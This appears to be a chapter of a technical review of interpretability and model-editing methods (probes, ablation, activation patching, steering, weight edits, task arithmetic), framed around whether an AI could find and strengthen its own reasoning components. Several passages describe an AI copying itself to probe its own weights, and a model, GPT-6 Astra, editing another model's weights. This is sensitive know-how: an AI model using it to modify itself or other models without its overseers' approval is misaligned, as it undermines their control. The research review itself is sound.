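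Language models have since partly confirmed what each of them expected. A single training procedure, short enough to describe in a few paragraphs, produces a system that can handle law, algebra and programming, so engineers didn't have to build a separate module for each subject to get general ability. But the procedure needs trillions of tokens of text, and the system stores a very large amount of learned content in billions of weights. The learning procedure is compact, but the reasoning it produces may not be, and the proposal to edit a trained model depends on whether it is.

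François Chollet, who designed the ARC reasoning puzzles, raised several objections to the idea of general intelligence in a 2017 essay. One relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Like the argument about inductive bias that Hall examined, they imply that a gain on some problems means a loss on others. Yudkowsky replied that the average includes vast numbers of problems with no pattern, which nobody meets. Real problems share structure, which is why brains that evolved to survive on the savanna can also design rockets.

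This reply refutes the claim that general methods are impossible, but it doesn't show that the best ones are simple. A commenter on the forum post *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* gives the counterexample of searching for high ground on a nearly flat plain with a hundred tall, sharp spikes. The plain has plenty of structure to exploit, but you have to find and climb each spike separately.

Chollet also argued that removing one bottleneck only exposes the next. He noted that science improves its own tools and methods, but its progress seems roughly steady even though the effort going into it has grown enormously. In the multiplication example, similarly, the first gain is large and the second is small. But the comparison with science has the same weakness as Hall's, because scientists' brains didn't improve.

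Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can raise with enough training data, and that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If so, an experimenter should test how quickly the changed model learns something unfamiliar, as well as how it scores on benchmarks.

The forum post tentatively favours the view that general intelligence is an ensemble of narrow methods, mainly because the human brain seems to work that way. Damage to one brain region can leave people unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and a rare condition impairs object recognition but not face recognition. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces. The post also mentions evidence for a more general learning ability. In people born blind, the visual part of the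 brain takes on other jobs, such as reading braille.

The commenter with the spikes replied that there are three possibilities: one method for everything, a fixed set of specialised methods, or a general process that creates specialised methods as needed. Improving a process that creates the others could help with many subjects at once. The post's author agreed that they had meant this kind of ensemble, but said that improving such a process mostly makes new subjects quicker to learn and doesn't make existing skills more accurate. If language models are like this, an AI could make a general improvement to itself and see almost no immediate change in its test scores.

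Another commenter asked why an AI couldn't simply learn every subject, since many copies can study in parallel. That would be a good way to become very capable, but the proposal is meant to replace this subject-by-subject learning.

### Telling the explanations apart in an AI

Correlations alone won't show which explanation is right. *Measuring mental capacity* fits both Spearman's and Thomson's models and describes them as statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking at more than correlations. If there are fewer causes than tests, the expected scores have to lie on a line, a plane or some other restricted surface, while Thomson's elements impose no such limit. But real scores contain noise, so they would scatter around the surface even if there were fewer causes than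 tests.

Krakauer tried to distinguish a shared mechanism in language models from the effects of shared data or the passage of time by subtracting the general factor and checking whether the remaining correlations were similar in two periods. On four benchmarks, four of the six correlations kept the same sign, but all four were negative, which the subtraction alone could explain. On five benchmarks, the correlation between competition mathematics and graduate science fell from 0.92 to 0.13. Krakauer calls the result mixed, and so few models could hardly support a firmer conclusion.

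An experimenter with access to a model's weights has better options, such as making two improvements separately and then together. Under Thomson's theory the gains should add up. Under the bottleneck theory the success rates of the steps multiply, so improving two steps together should gain more than the sum of the separate gains. Suppose a question takes four steps, two that succeed 90 per cent of the time and two that succeed 50 per cent of the time, so the chance of a correct answer is 0.20. Raising either weak step to 0.9 adds 0.16, and raising both adds 0.45, compared with the 0.32 that addition would give. An S-shaped relation between ability and score could by itself produce a gain of about 0.36, so the experimenter would need a lot of questions to tell the two theories apart.

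Mutualism differs from the other three explanations in when it predicts that gains will spread across tasks. An experimenter can compare the changed model with the original right after the change, train both on the same new material, and compare them again. If the change helps with only one kind of task at first and the advantage spreads during training, the abilities probably support one another's growth. If scores on a dozen unlike tests improve immediately, such growth can't be the reason, because the model hasn't trained since the change.

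Very narrow tests could also help, and they don't require any editing. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, the correlations in Thomson's theory are a product of imperfect measurement and would disappear if each test measured only one thing. Under mutualism they would remain, because the abilities themselves have become correlated. Nobody has managed to write such tests for people. With a language model, a researcher might get closer by measuring the output of individual components.

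The experimenter has to improve parts, not just remove them. In the first bottleneck example, removing any of the four steps drops the score from 0.36 to zero, so all four look equally important. But raising the weak step to 0.9 adds 0.29 to the score, while perfecting a strong step adds only 0.04.

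## Finding the parts of a model that reasoning depends on

To strengthen a weak step, a researcher or an AI first has to find where the model carries it out. The parts can be very small. Each attention block has several attention heads, which work separately. Each MLP block has thousands of neurons, which are the numbers between its first grid and its second. The small model described earlier has 16,384 neurons in every layer, about half a million in all. A part can also be a direction in the hidden states that doesn't line up with any single neuron.

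### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off a model's hidden states. The researcher needs labeled examples, such as reasoning steps that do or don't go back over earlier work. They run the model on these examples, record a list of numbers a at one location, and look for a list of weights θ such that

p = σ(θ · a)

is close to 1 for one kind of step and close to 0 for the other. (The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.) This gives an accuracy for each location, as well as the direction θ.

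In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) fitted a probe to every attention head of a model with 1.5 billion weights. They collected the model's written reasoning on 500 mathematics problems and split it into steps at the blank lines. If a step contained a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", they labeled it non-linear, a category meant to cover checking and backtracking. Probes on some heads classified steps correctly more than 85 per cent of the time, while probes on randomly chosen tokens did little better than chance. Most of these "cognitive heads", as Zhang and colleagues call them, are in the deeper layers.

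Each probe used the token at the end of a step, where a head can still attend to the earlier word "Wait". A probe might therefore be accurate only because the head responds to that word. To test whether the heads affect reasoning, Zhang and colleagues averaged each head's output over the non-linear steps, then subtracted a multiple of this average from the 7 per cent of heads with the most accurate probes while the model worked. On one problem, the model normally took 17 steps, but it took 12 when they suppressed the pattern and 45 when they amplified it. Its answer was correct each time. The number of steps hardly changed when they did the same to the 7 per cent of heads with the least accurate probes.

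These heads seem to matter outside mathematics too. Zhang and colleagues chose the heads and directions using only mathematics problems. Suppressing the pattern still raised a 32-billion-weight model's score from 56.3 to 59.3 per cent in programming and from 77.1 to 78.7 per cent in calendar planning. Its largest gain was on GPQA Diamond, from 32.3 to 40.9 per cent, but the starting score was close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so something may have been wrong with the model's answers before the change. A 30-billion-weight model did not improve on GPQA Diamond but rose from 66.5 to 73.1 per cent in programming.

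Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to cutting redundant reasoning, which suggests that the heads control how much the model rechecks its work rather than the quality of each step. In two smaller models, steering worked best on about 38 per cent of all heads, so they are not a very compact part of the model.

A probe is a classifier that can read information from parts of a model that don't use it, and the usual mistake is to assume that they do. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) found that probes could predict from most attention heads whether an answer would be correct, but steering the heads whose probes predicted best cut one model's score on a mathematics test from 40.8 to 23.6 per cent.

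### Ablation and the search for a general network

Ablation tests whether a model depends on a part. The researcher sets the values of some heads or neurons to zero, or less often to their averages, and measures how far the model's score on a test falls.

If zero is far from the values a neuron normally produces, setting its output to zero can make the rest of the model fail for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier work that claimed to find a "language network" in language models. The damage in that work could have come from silencing outlier neurons, regardless of what those neurons do.

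In the human brain, certain frontal and parietal regions, known as the multiple-demand network, become more active as a task gets harder, whether it involves arithmetic, logic or memory. A similar network in language models would be an obvious place to look for a bottleneck shared across tasks. Badr AlKhamissi and others searched for such a network by comparing activity during hard and easy arithmetic, a method taken from brain imaging, and got some promising early results.

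Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) reported discouraging results in a follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with between 3 and 90 billion weights. They separately silenced the 1 per cent of units that the arithmetic comparison ranked highest, the 1 per cent it ranked lowest, and a random 1 per cent. Silencing the top units did not do significantly more damage than silencing the others. On MATH, a set of competition problems, silencing the lowest-ranked units did the most damage.

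Jamaa and colleagues also selected units for reasoning about other people's false beliefs. Silencing the arithmetic units harmed this ability more than silencing the units selected for it. The method probably hadn't found a general reasoning network, though damage to one could produce this result. Such damage should also harm mathematics, and silencing the arithmetic units harmed mathematics no more than silencing random units did. The experiment also set units to zero, so some of the damage may have been unrelated to the units' normal function.

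*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports 586 units that respond more to multi-step arithmetic than to questions about stories. The difference is about half a standard deviation, compared with 1.4 standard deviations for units that respond to language. Comparing arithmetic with stories is a weak test of generality because it would pick out units that handle only numbers as readily as units that handle anything difficult.

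### Swapping hidden states between two runs

A researcher can avoid artificial values by copying real ones from another run. For example, the researcher records the model's internal values as it solves 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, then runs the second problem again with one value replaced by the corresponding value from the first. If the answer shifts from 102 toward 101, that value affects the answer. Repeating this at each location measures how much each one changes the answer.

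Testing half a million neurons this way would take half a million runs. A shortcut called attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

effect of neuron i ≈ (a′ᵢ − aᵢ) · ∂D/∂aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the neuron's value on the second problem, a′ᵢ is its value on the first, and D is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. One gradient calculation gives the last factor for every neuron. The estimate is accurate only if the effect grows in proportion to the change in the neuron's value, so a researcher should confirm it by ablation.

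In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. Twenty of the tasks were formal (arithmetic, logic or code), and the rest concerned language, physical objects or people. For each task, they selected the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons. On average, two tasks of the same kind shared 12.9 per cent of these neurons, compared with 3.0 per cent for two tasks of different kinds.

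They then replaced the selected neurons' values with values from the alternative version of each problem and tested the models on the other tasks:

| Neurons selected for | Average drop on other tasks of the same kind (percentage points) | Average drop on tasks of different kinds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
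| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The neurons that matter for arithmetic also matter somewhat for logic and code, but much less for reasoning about objects or people. Some of the 32 points must come from closely related tasks, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. But vocabulary alone doesn't explain the pattern, because in GPT-2, an older model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from everything else but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another.

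The results don't rule out a general part. Two random selections of 0.1 per cent would share only about 0.05 per cent of their neurons, so even the selections for different kinds of task overlap far more than they would by chance. The shared neurons might do something important, or they might only affect the form of the answer.

The method can also barely detect a general process that behaves the same way on both of the problems being compared. If a neuron behaves identically on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, perhaps because it tracks the instruction to add, the difference in the formula is zero, and so is the neuron's estimated effect. The method could therefore miss a process that keeps track of the goal during every task. The models also had to answer immediately, without the long written reasoning in which losing track of a goal would probably do the most harm.

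### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far require the researcher to choose a property or a pair of problems in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a way to look for parts without doing so. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The directions d, known as features, are the same for every hidden state, and the amounts f vary. Training minimises

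‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, so most of the amounts end up at zero. The researcher supplies a large collection of hidden states and gets back the list of features and the texts on which each is active.

Someone still has to work out from those texts what each feature does, and mistakes usually happen at this step. A feature that is active whenever the model solves a problem might contribute to the solution, or might only respond to phrases such as "let me check". Dutta and colleagues describe how earlier researchers compared a model's states when it answers directly with its states when it works step by step, and found a feature that brings out reasoning. Such a comparison can also pick out features for length and style. Searching a whole model also takes a lot of computation, because each layer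 needs its own autoencoder.

### Comparing weights before and after reasoning training

Researchers can also study a model whose reasoning has already improved through training. They subtract its weights before that training from its weights afterwards to see which ones changed.

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of ten models before and after training. Reinforcement learning, which makes successful answers more probable, had changed only 5 to 30 per cent of the weights, while training on example answers had changed 85 per cent or more. They then repeated two of the reinforcement-learning runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models had almost exactly the same weights as the fully trained ones, and one scored 72.2 per cent on a mathematics test, compared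 with 69.8 per cent for its fully trained counterpart.

The changed weights were scattered through nearly every layer and weight matrix in similar proportions, so this result gives little support to the idea that reasoning depends on a small part of the model. The changes were also almost full-rank, so they didn't reduce to a few simple patterns.

The small share of changed weights depends on how change is measured. Mukherjee and colleagues treated a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001, but many weights are so small that a change of this size matters. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues applied a stricter test to newer models in *The Path Not Taken* (2025) and found that between 36 and 92 per cent of weights were unchanged. The lowest figures came from long training on a mixture of subjects, which changed nearly two thirds of the weights.

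Rounding explains much of what remains. Models usually run with their weights stored in a 16-bit format, which keeps two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that an update has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight to show up in this format. For a weight of 0.01 that is about 0.00004, while a typical update in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small updates add up, but it would take about 13 typical updates in the same direction to change the 16-bit weight.

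Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 per cent of the 16-bit weights stayed the same at each step of reinforcement learning, even though about 99 per cent had nonzero gradients. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in the higher-precision copy of a 30-billion-weight model, only 0.54 per cent of weights were unchanged after an update. Reinforcement learning thus adjusts nearly all the weights slightly.

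The larger changes tend to fall in the same places. Zhu and colleagues compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different methods and data, with some runs using mathematics and others code. In one layer, the overlap between the changed weights was about 0.58, where chance would give about 0.43. The effect disappeared when they rotated the starting weights in a way that left the model's outputs the same. The places that training changes therefore depend on how the model's weights happen to represent its computation, as well as on what it computes, so the overlap does not by itself show that the model has a general reasoning part.

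An AI that tries to read its own weights faces the same difficulty, because many sets of weights compute the same function. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of swapping two neurons along with their connections, which changes the weights but not the outputs.

### From finding a part to improving it

Even if one of these methods finds a part on which all reasoning depends, that part may already work as well as it can, like the strong steps in the bottleneck example. Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence that the weights that matter most to a model's existing computation can be a poor place to improve it. When they restricted reinforcement learning to the "principal" weights, those that contribute most to the main patterns in each grid, they got the worst results of the options they tried. Training only small weights outside this group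 worked nearly as well as training all the weights.

Ablation alone is not enough, but a researcher can also try both strengthening and weakening a part, as Zhang and colleagues did with attention heads, and keep it as a candidate if some adjustment raises the score. The search then depends on trying changes, and knowing where a part is only helps the researcher decide which changes to try first.

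Ablation can also miss important parts because other parts compensate. If either of two heads can carry out a step, removing one has no effect, so a search that removes one head at a time will miss both. Removing both together would reveal the step, but a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* argues for looking for sets of parts that are sufficient as well as necessary. A researcher can test whether a set is sufficient by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the model still does the task. A set that passes includes every essential part, although it may leave out a backup. Compensation could also weaken an improvement if later layers cancel a change that wasn't present in training.

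In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give the most direct evidence that finding a part of a model may not help with changing it. They studied 652 facts learned by GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. For example, when given the beginning of a sentence about the Space Needle's location, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 92 per cent. Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" reduced this to 0.1 per cent. The researchers then restored the original values a few layers at a time to see which layers brought the answer back. The fact appears to be in those layers.

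Hase and colleagues then replaced each fact with a false one by editing the weights of a single layer, and repeated this at several layers. They tested whether edits worked best in the layers that had restored the answer. At the layer that the editing method normally uses, the correlation between restoring the answer and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding each fact's location raised this to 94.8 per cent. Erasing or strengthening facts gave similar results.

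One suggested explanation is that information accumulates from layer to layer, so editing one layer can override what several others contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, even if only some of them do.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares several ways of locating facts in a model and finds that some help with editing. Edits were more robust when they targeted the components that look up a fact than when they targeted those that turn it into an answer. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) questions whether a successful edit shows that the right location was found. In its main example, a successful edit seemed to confirm where a model handled truthfulness, but with the best possible edit at each location, editing the supposed location worked no better than editing a random one.

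None of these experiments concerned reasoning, which may be easier or harder to locate than a fact. Still, they show that an AI shouldn't assume the best place to edit is where a probe or a swap gives the strongest result. It may also have to repeat the search after every round of changes. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) is about the pitfalls of relying on a fixed location while further training changes the model.

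### What a model can report about itself

An outside researcher can use all these methods as well as the model can. The model would have an advantage if it could tell what was going on inside it without them. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this to hunger. You know you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from outward signs. Philosophers call this kind of self-knowledge privileged access.

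A model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence that it can identify what produced that answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but usually did not acknowledge them in their written reasoning. An AI that relied on its own written reasoning to find out why it had failed could easily identify the wrong cause.

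A better test is whether a model can describe itself more accurately than an observer with the same evidence. Early work found that after writing a sentence, a model could often report whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token, was high or low. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared such reports with predictions by other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence. According to the summary in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a model's report follows the style of its text and not the actual setting, so any reader could use the same clue.

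Other experiments are more favourable, including two described in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026). In one, by Felix Binder and others, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model with the same information did. The model had been trained for this, and it might have succeeded by working through what it would do, without inspecting its internal states. In the other, Plunkett and others trained models to give different features randomly chosen weights when making choices, and the models then reported these weights accurately. Such reports could be useful for self-improvement, although the models may have learned facts about themselves during training instead of observing their decisions as they made them.

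*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests more directly whether a model has access to its own hidden states. The experimenter finds the direction for a concept, adds it to the model's hidden states while the model runs, and asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. In some trials, Anthropic's Claude models detected the change and named the concept. When the direction for text in capital letters was added, for example, a model mentioned something overly intense and loud. The paper cautions that the situation is unnatural and the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

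*Latent Introspection* (2026) repeated the test on a 32-billion-weight model that anyone can download. When asked whether someone had added a concept, the model's most likely answer was always no. A prompt explaining how a model might have access to its earlier hidden states raised the detection rate to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by 0.6 per cent. The model evidently had some information that it didn't report by default.

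Singh and colleagues question what these models detect. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model toward a concept, with no outside change to its hidden states. Four models often misclassified this as a concept added to their hidden states, even when instructed to distinguish the two. The models may therefore detect that something is unusual without identifying the kind of change.

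Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which a model was given examples labeled according to its own hidden states and had to label new ones. A simple classifier given only the input did at least as well as the model. When they made the labels depend on an arbitrary direction unrelated to the text's meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

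*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) answers part of this criticism by changing the hidden states while keeping the visible text the same. The models' reports changed with the hidden states, so the reports can't have come from the text alone. The evidence for privileged access is therefore mixed, as *Agentic Large Language Models* also concludes, but some access probably exists.

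Even a reliable version of this ability would fall well short of what the proposal requires, because noticing an added concept is much easier than knowing which layer limits one's algebra. None of these experiments asked a model to find a weakness in itself. But an AI with access to its own files doesn't have to rely on introspection. It can copy itself and use probes, ablation and swapping on the copy. In later experiments, a 27-billion-weight model read its own hidden states, and GPT-6 Astra worked from the raw weights of another model.

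## Changing a part by steering or by editing weights

Once a search has found a candidate part, such as a few attention heads or a direction in the hidden states, there are two simple ways to change it. Steering adds numbers to the hidden states while the model runs, without changing the weights. A weight edit changes the weights themselves, so it affects every later run. Some weight edits are equivalent to steering.

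### Steering along a direction

Zhang and colleagues were steering when they subtracted an average pattern from attention heads. Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, did something similar to whole hidden states. They wanted to control how long a model reasons before it answers, and their method has four steps:

1. Have the model solve 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Put the solutions with more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning in one group and those with fewer than 100 in another.
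2. Record the hidden states at each layer and average them within each group.
3. Subtract the short group's average from the long group's. The result, v, is the direction for longer reasoning.
4. While the model works on new problems, add a small multiple of v to the hidden states at every layer: h ← h + αv.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (2, 5) for long reasoning and (2, 1) for short. Then v is (0, 4). With α = 0.05, steering towards longer reasoning turns a hidden state of (3, 4) into (3, 4.2), and steering towards shorter reasoning turns it into (3, 3.8).

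Computing v takes little compute, since it needs only two averages and no gradients. But v contains everything that differed between the groups. Problems that got short reasoning were probably easier, so v may partly represent difficulty. Using many examples removes only accidental differences. An older version, described in *From Weights to Activations* (2026), compares a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", so it doesn't remove even those.

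In three reasoning models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion weights, the direction controlled the length of the reasoning as intended. Shortening the reasoning made all three models less accurate. Lengthening it improved the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy on GSM8K by up to 10 per cent but lowered the smallest model's by about as much. Longer reasoning did not consistently help on hard competition problems.

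### How a weight edit can do the same job

Take a weight matrix W that turns an input h into an output Wh, which the layer adds to the running sum. Let u be a direction scaled to length 1. The number u·Wh then measures how much of the output lies along u. Now replace W with

W′ = (I − a·uuᵀ)W

Here I is the matrix that leaves any list of numbers unchanged, and uuᵀ is the matrix that keeps only the part of a list that lies along u. Multiplying out gives

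W′h = Wh − a(u·Wh)u

The edited layer therefore produces its old output minus a multiple of u, as steering would. For example, if the old output Wh is (3, 4), u is (0, 1) and a is 0.05, then u·Wh is 4. The edit subtracts 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 from the second number, which gives (3, 3.8), the same result as steering towards shorter reasoning in the example above.

The two agree for this token but not for others, because the size of the edit's push depends on the output:

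| Original output | After subtracting a fixed (0, 0.2) | After the weight edit with a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (3, 3.8) | (3, 3.8) |
| (3, 0) | (3, −0.2) | (3, 0) |
| (3, −4) | (3, −4.2) | (3, −3.8) |

Steering moves every output by the same amount. The weight edit instead multiplies the part of the layer's output along u by 1 − a, so it has no effect when that part is zero. A value of a between 0 and 1 shrinks the part, a = 1 removes it, a negative a strengthens it, and a value above 1 reverses its sign. GPT-6 Astra's edit of another model used a = 6, which multiplies the part by −5.

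Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put both kinds of change into one formula:

output = (W + ΔW)h + (b + Δb)

The bias b is a list of numbers that some layers add whatever the input is. Steering changes only b, while a weight edit of the kind above changes W.

A weight edit can act like a bias even in a model that has no biases. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, trained small sets of weights in one such model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to stop it from looping. The training concentrated on weights that multiply four internal values, all of which hardly change from token to token. One averaged −2.69 with a standard deviation of only 0.07. Changing the weights that multiply a nearly constant number adds nearly the same list of numbers at every token, which is steering.

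Syed checked this by calculating three fixed vectors from an edit confined to those weights and adding the vectors to the unedited model. The steered model scored 45.8 per cent on 96 competition problems, compared with 42.7 per cent for the edited model and 11.5 per cent for the original. A larger edit of 139,750 weights, also trained only on mathematics, raised the score on GSM8K from 13.6 to 56.1 per cent. The programming score fell from 27.4 to 23.8 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

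Sun and colleagues turned their own direction into a weight edit with a = 1. They picked the 2 per cent of attention heads that wrote most strongly in the direction of short reasoning and removed that component from the heads' output weights, which make up about 0.1 per cent of the model's weights. The 8-billion-weight model's score rose from 82.3 to 89.0 per cent on GSM8K, but only from 87.3 to 87.6 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

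The edit was also more selective than steering. Average reasoning length changed by less than 7 per cent in each model, but the shortest 5 per cent of the 8-billion-weight model's answers on MATH-500 became almost twice as long. The smallest model made the biggest gain, from 68.5 to 86.2 per cent on multiple-choice elementary mathematics. However, part of this gain came from following the format, because the unedited model sometimes wrote its own answer instead of choosing an option. All the tests were in mathematics.

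In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that a small change to the weights that read a hidden state (editing) has nearly the same form as a small change to the hidden state itself (steering). They then trained steering functions that change the hidden state by an amount that depends on that state, and applied them after each layer. These functions have 0.04 per cent as many parameters as the model, and training them came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of the accuracy from training every weight.

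Steering and editing weights still differ in some ways. After an MLP block, the hidden state is x + F(x), where x is the state before the block and F(x) is what the block added. Editing the block's output weights changes only F(x), but steering after the block acts on the sum. Adila and colleagues found that training steering and weight edits together could beat either one alone by up to 3.8 per cent.

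Steering and editing also fail in the same way when they are too strong. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of both in two models with 7 and 9 billion weights, using concepts such as power-seeking. As the strength grew, the models favoured the chosen concept more, at first in proportion to the strength and then with diminishing gains. Their ability to write coherent, relevant text was greatest near zero strength and declined from there. Xu and colleagues suggest that normal hidden states occupy a limited region, and that later layers have only learned to handle states near it. If the same holds for reasoning, an AI can't expect a change ten times as strong to bring ten times the improvement.

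### Steering towards correct answers

Sun and colleagues had to decide in advance that length mattered. Dutta and colleagues avoided that kind of choice by relying only on whether the model's answers were right. They gave three models mathematics problems with a prompt that asked for the answer without any working, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token of the prompt. For each head, the direction was its average output on problems the model got right minus its average output on those it got wrong.

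The heads that best predict correctness had turned out to be poor places to steer, so Dutta and colleagues ranked heads by their estimated effect on the first token of the answer. Correct answers often began with "To", as in "To find the total", and wrong ones with a dollar sign. A head ranked highly if steering along its direction favoured the openings of correct answers. The researchers steered the eight highest-ranked heads in a band of late layers.

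| Model | GSM8K, direct answer (%) | Steered (%) | Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.2 | 89.8 | 92.3 |
| Gemma4-12B | 49.4 | 88.0 | 96.1 |

The abstract gives an average gain of 16 points on GSM8K, although the gains in these three models average 23. The last column matters more, because steering made the models write out some working before answering, which a better prompt also does. The main benefit of steering is that the models' answers were 20 to 70 per cent shorter than those they gave to the step-by-step prompt.

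The controls show that both the choice of heads and the direction matter. On MATH-500, steering the chosen heads raised Llama's score from 40.8 to 45.0 per cent. Steering eight random heads from the same layers gave 41.1, and steering the chosen heads in a random direction gave 39.7. On GSM8K, reversing the direction cut the score from 65.0 to 46.8 per cent. Steering a single head was enough to raise it from 65.0 to 75.1.

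Dutta and colleagues also tested whether a setting found on one set of problems worked on another without adjustment. The GSM8K setting raised scores on GSM-Plus, which consists of altered GSM8K problems, from 60.4 to 71.1 per cent for Llama and from 65.6 to 80.4 per cent for Qwen. A setting found on competition problems raised Qwen's score on HARP, a harder competition set, from 35.4 to 49.1 per cent, but raised Llama's only from 21.5 to 22.7 per cent.

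These tests measure transfer only within mathematics, so they don't show whether one setting would help with law or programming. The method needs no gradients, but it needs a large set of problems with known answers, plus 300 more for choosing the layers and the strength. It would be hard to use on tasks where answers can't be graded automatically.

### Steering a base model to reason

A base model has learned to predict text but has not had the later training that produces a reasoning model. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested how far steering could close the gap between the two.

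They first trained a small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's hidden states, averaged over each sentence. This sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, meant to correspond to operations such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then ran the base model on the reasoning model's text and found the tokens where the base model would have written something different. For each category, they trained a vector that, when added to the base model's hidden state at one of these tokens, made the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model had written.

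In the final test the base model wrote the solution, with the reasoning model running alongside. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's hidden state determined the category, and the software added that category's vector to the base model's hidden state. A small network set the strength. The measure of success was

share of gap recovered = (steered − base) / (reasoning − base)

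where each term is a score. One 32-billion-weight base model scored 69.5 per cent on GSM8K, its reasoning counterpart 97.2 and the steered base model 95.5, so steering recovered about 94 per cent of the gap. On MATH-500 the same pair recovered about 60 per cent.

The result depended on how the reasoning model had been trained. Across three sets of mathematics problems, steering recovered an average of 76 per cent of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11 per cent for four trained to imitate a stronger model's written solutions. The 32-billion-weight models can be compared closely because both kinds started from the same base model and scored about 97 per cent on GSM8K. Steering the base model towards the imitation-trained one brought its score only to 78.4 per cent.

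Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while imitation also changes the operations. They acknowledge that their way of training the vectors might simply work less well for models trained by imitation.

They ran four controls on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, for which the full method recovered about 77 per cent:

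- Adding the vector of a randomly chosen category recovered 20 to 28 per cent.
- Replacing the trained vectors with random ones of the same length made the base model worse than it was without steering.
- Randomising both the vectors and the categories, so that only the strengths were right, gave no improvement either.
- Steering at random tokens recovered 28 per cent for the large pair and made the small one worse.

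The first two controls suggest that the trained vectors have something in common, since even the wrong trained vector helped, while a random vector added at the same tokens did harm.

The method's drawback for self-improvement is that it needs a better model to decide when to steer. It steered only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens in the reinforcement-learning pairs, but the better model had to run throughout. An AI without a better model would have to learn when to steer some other way, and a model that has already had reinforcement learning has presumably learned much of this. The evaluation also covered only mathematics. The autoencoders were trained on questions in many subjects, but their categories still leaned towards numerical work.

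### Borrowing the difference between two models

Another option is to copy a reasoning model's changes directly. Someone subtracts the base model's weights from the reasoning model's and adds the difference to a third model:

W_new = W_third + s(W_reasoning − W_base)

where s sets the strength. This is a form of task arithmetic. If the third model is the base model itself and s is 1, the result is just the reasoning model. The useful case is one in which the third model started from the same base but learned something else, such as medicine or a new language.

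The arithmetic takes very little compute, but it requires a reasoning model that has already been trained. The models must also share a starting point, because unrelated models may order their neurons differently, which would make the difference meaningless. The difference also includes everything the training changed. If the reasoning model learned to write longer answers or put them in a box, the third model may pick up those habits along with any better reasoning, and they may suit mathematics better than law.

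*First-Order Steering* (2026) converts weight differences like these into steering vectors. It calculates how each hidden state would change if a small amount of the difference were added to the weights, then averages these changes over many inputs. The average is a fixed vector that can be added to the hidden states during a run. Unlike the change to the weights, it shifts them by the same amount for every input, as in the middle column of the table of outputs.

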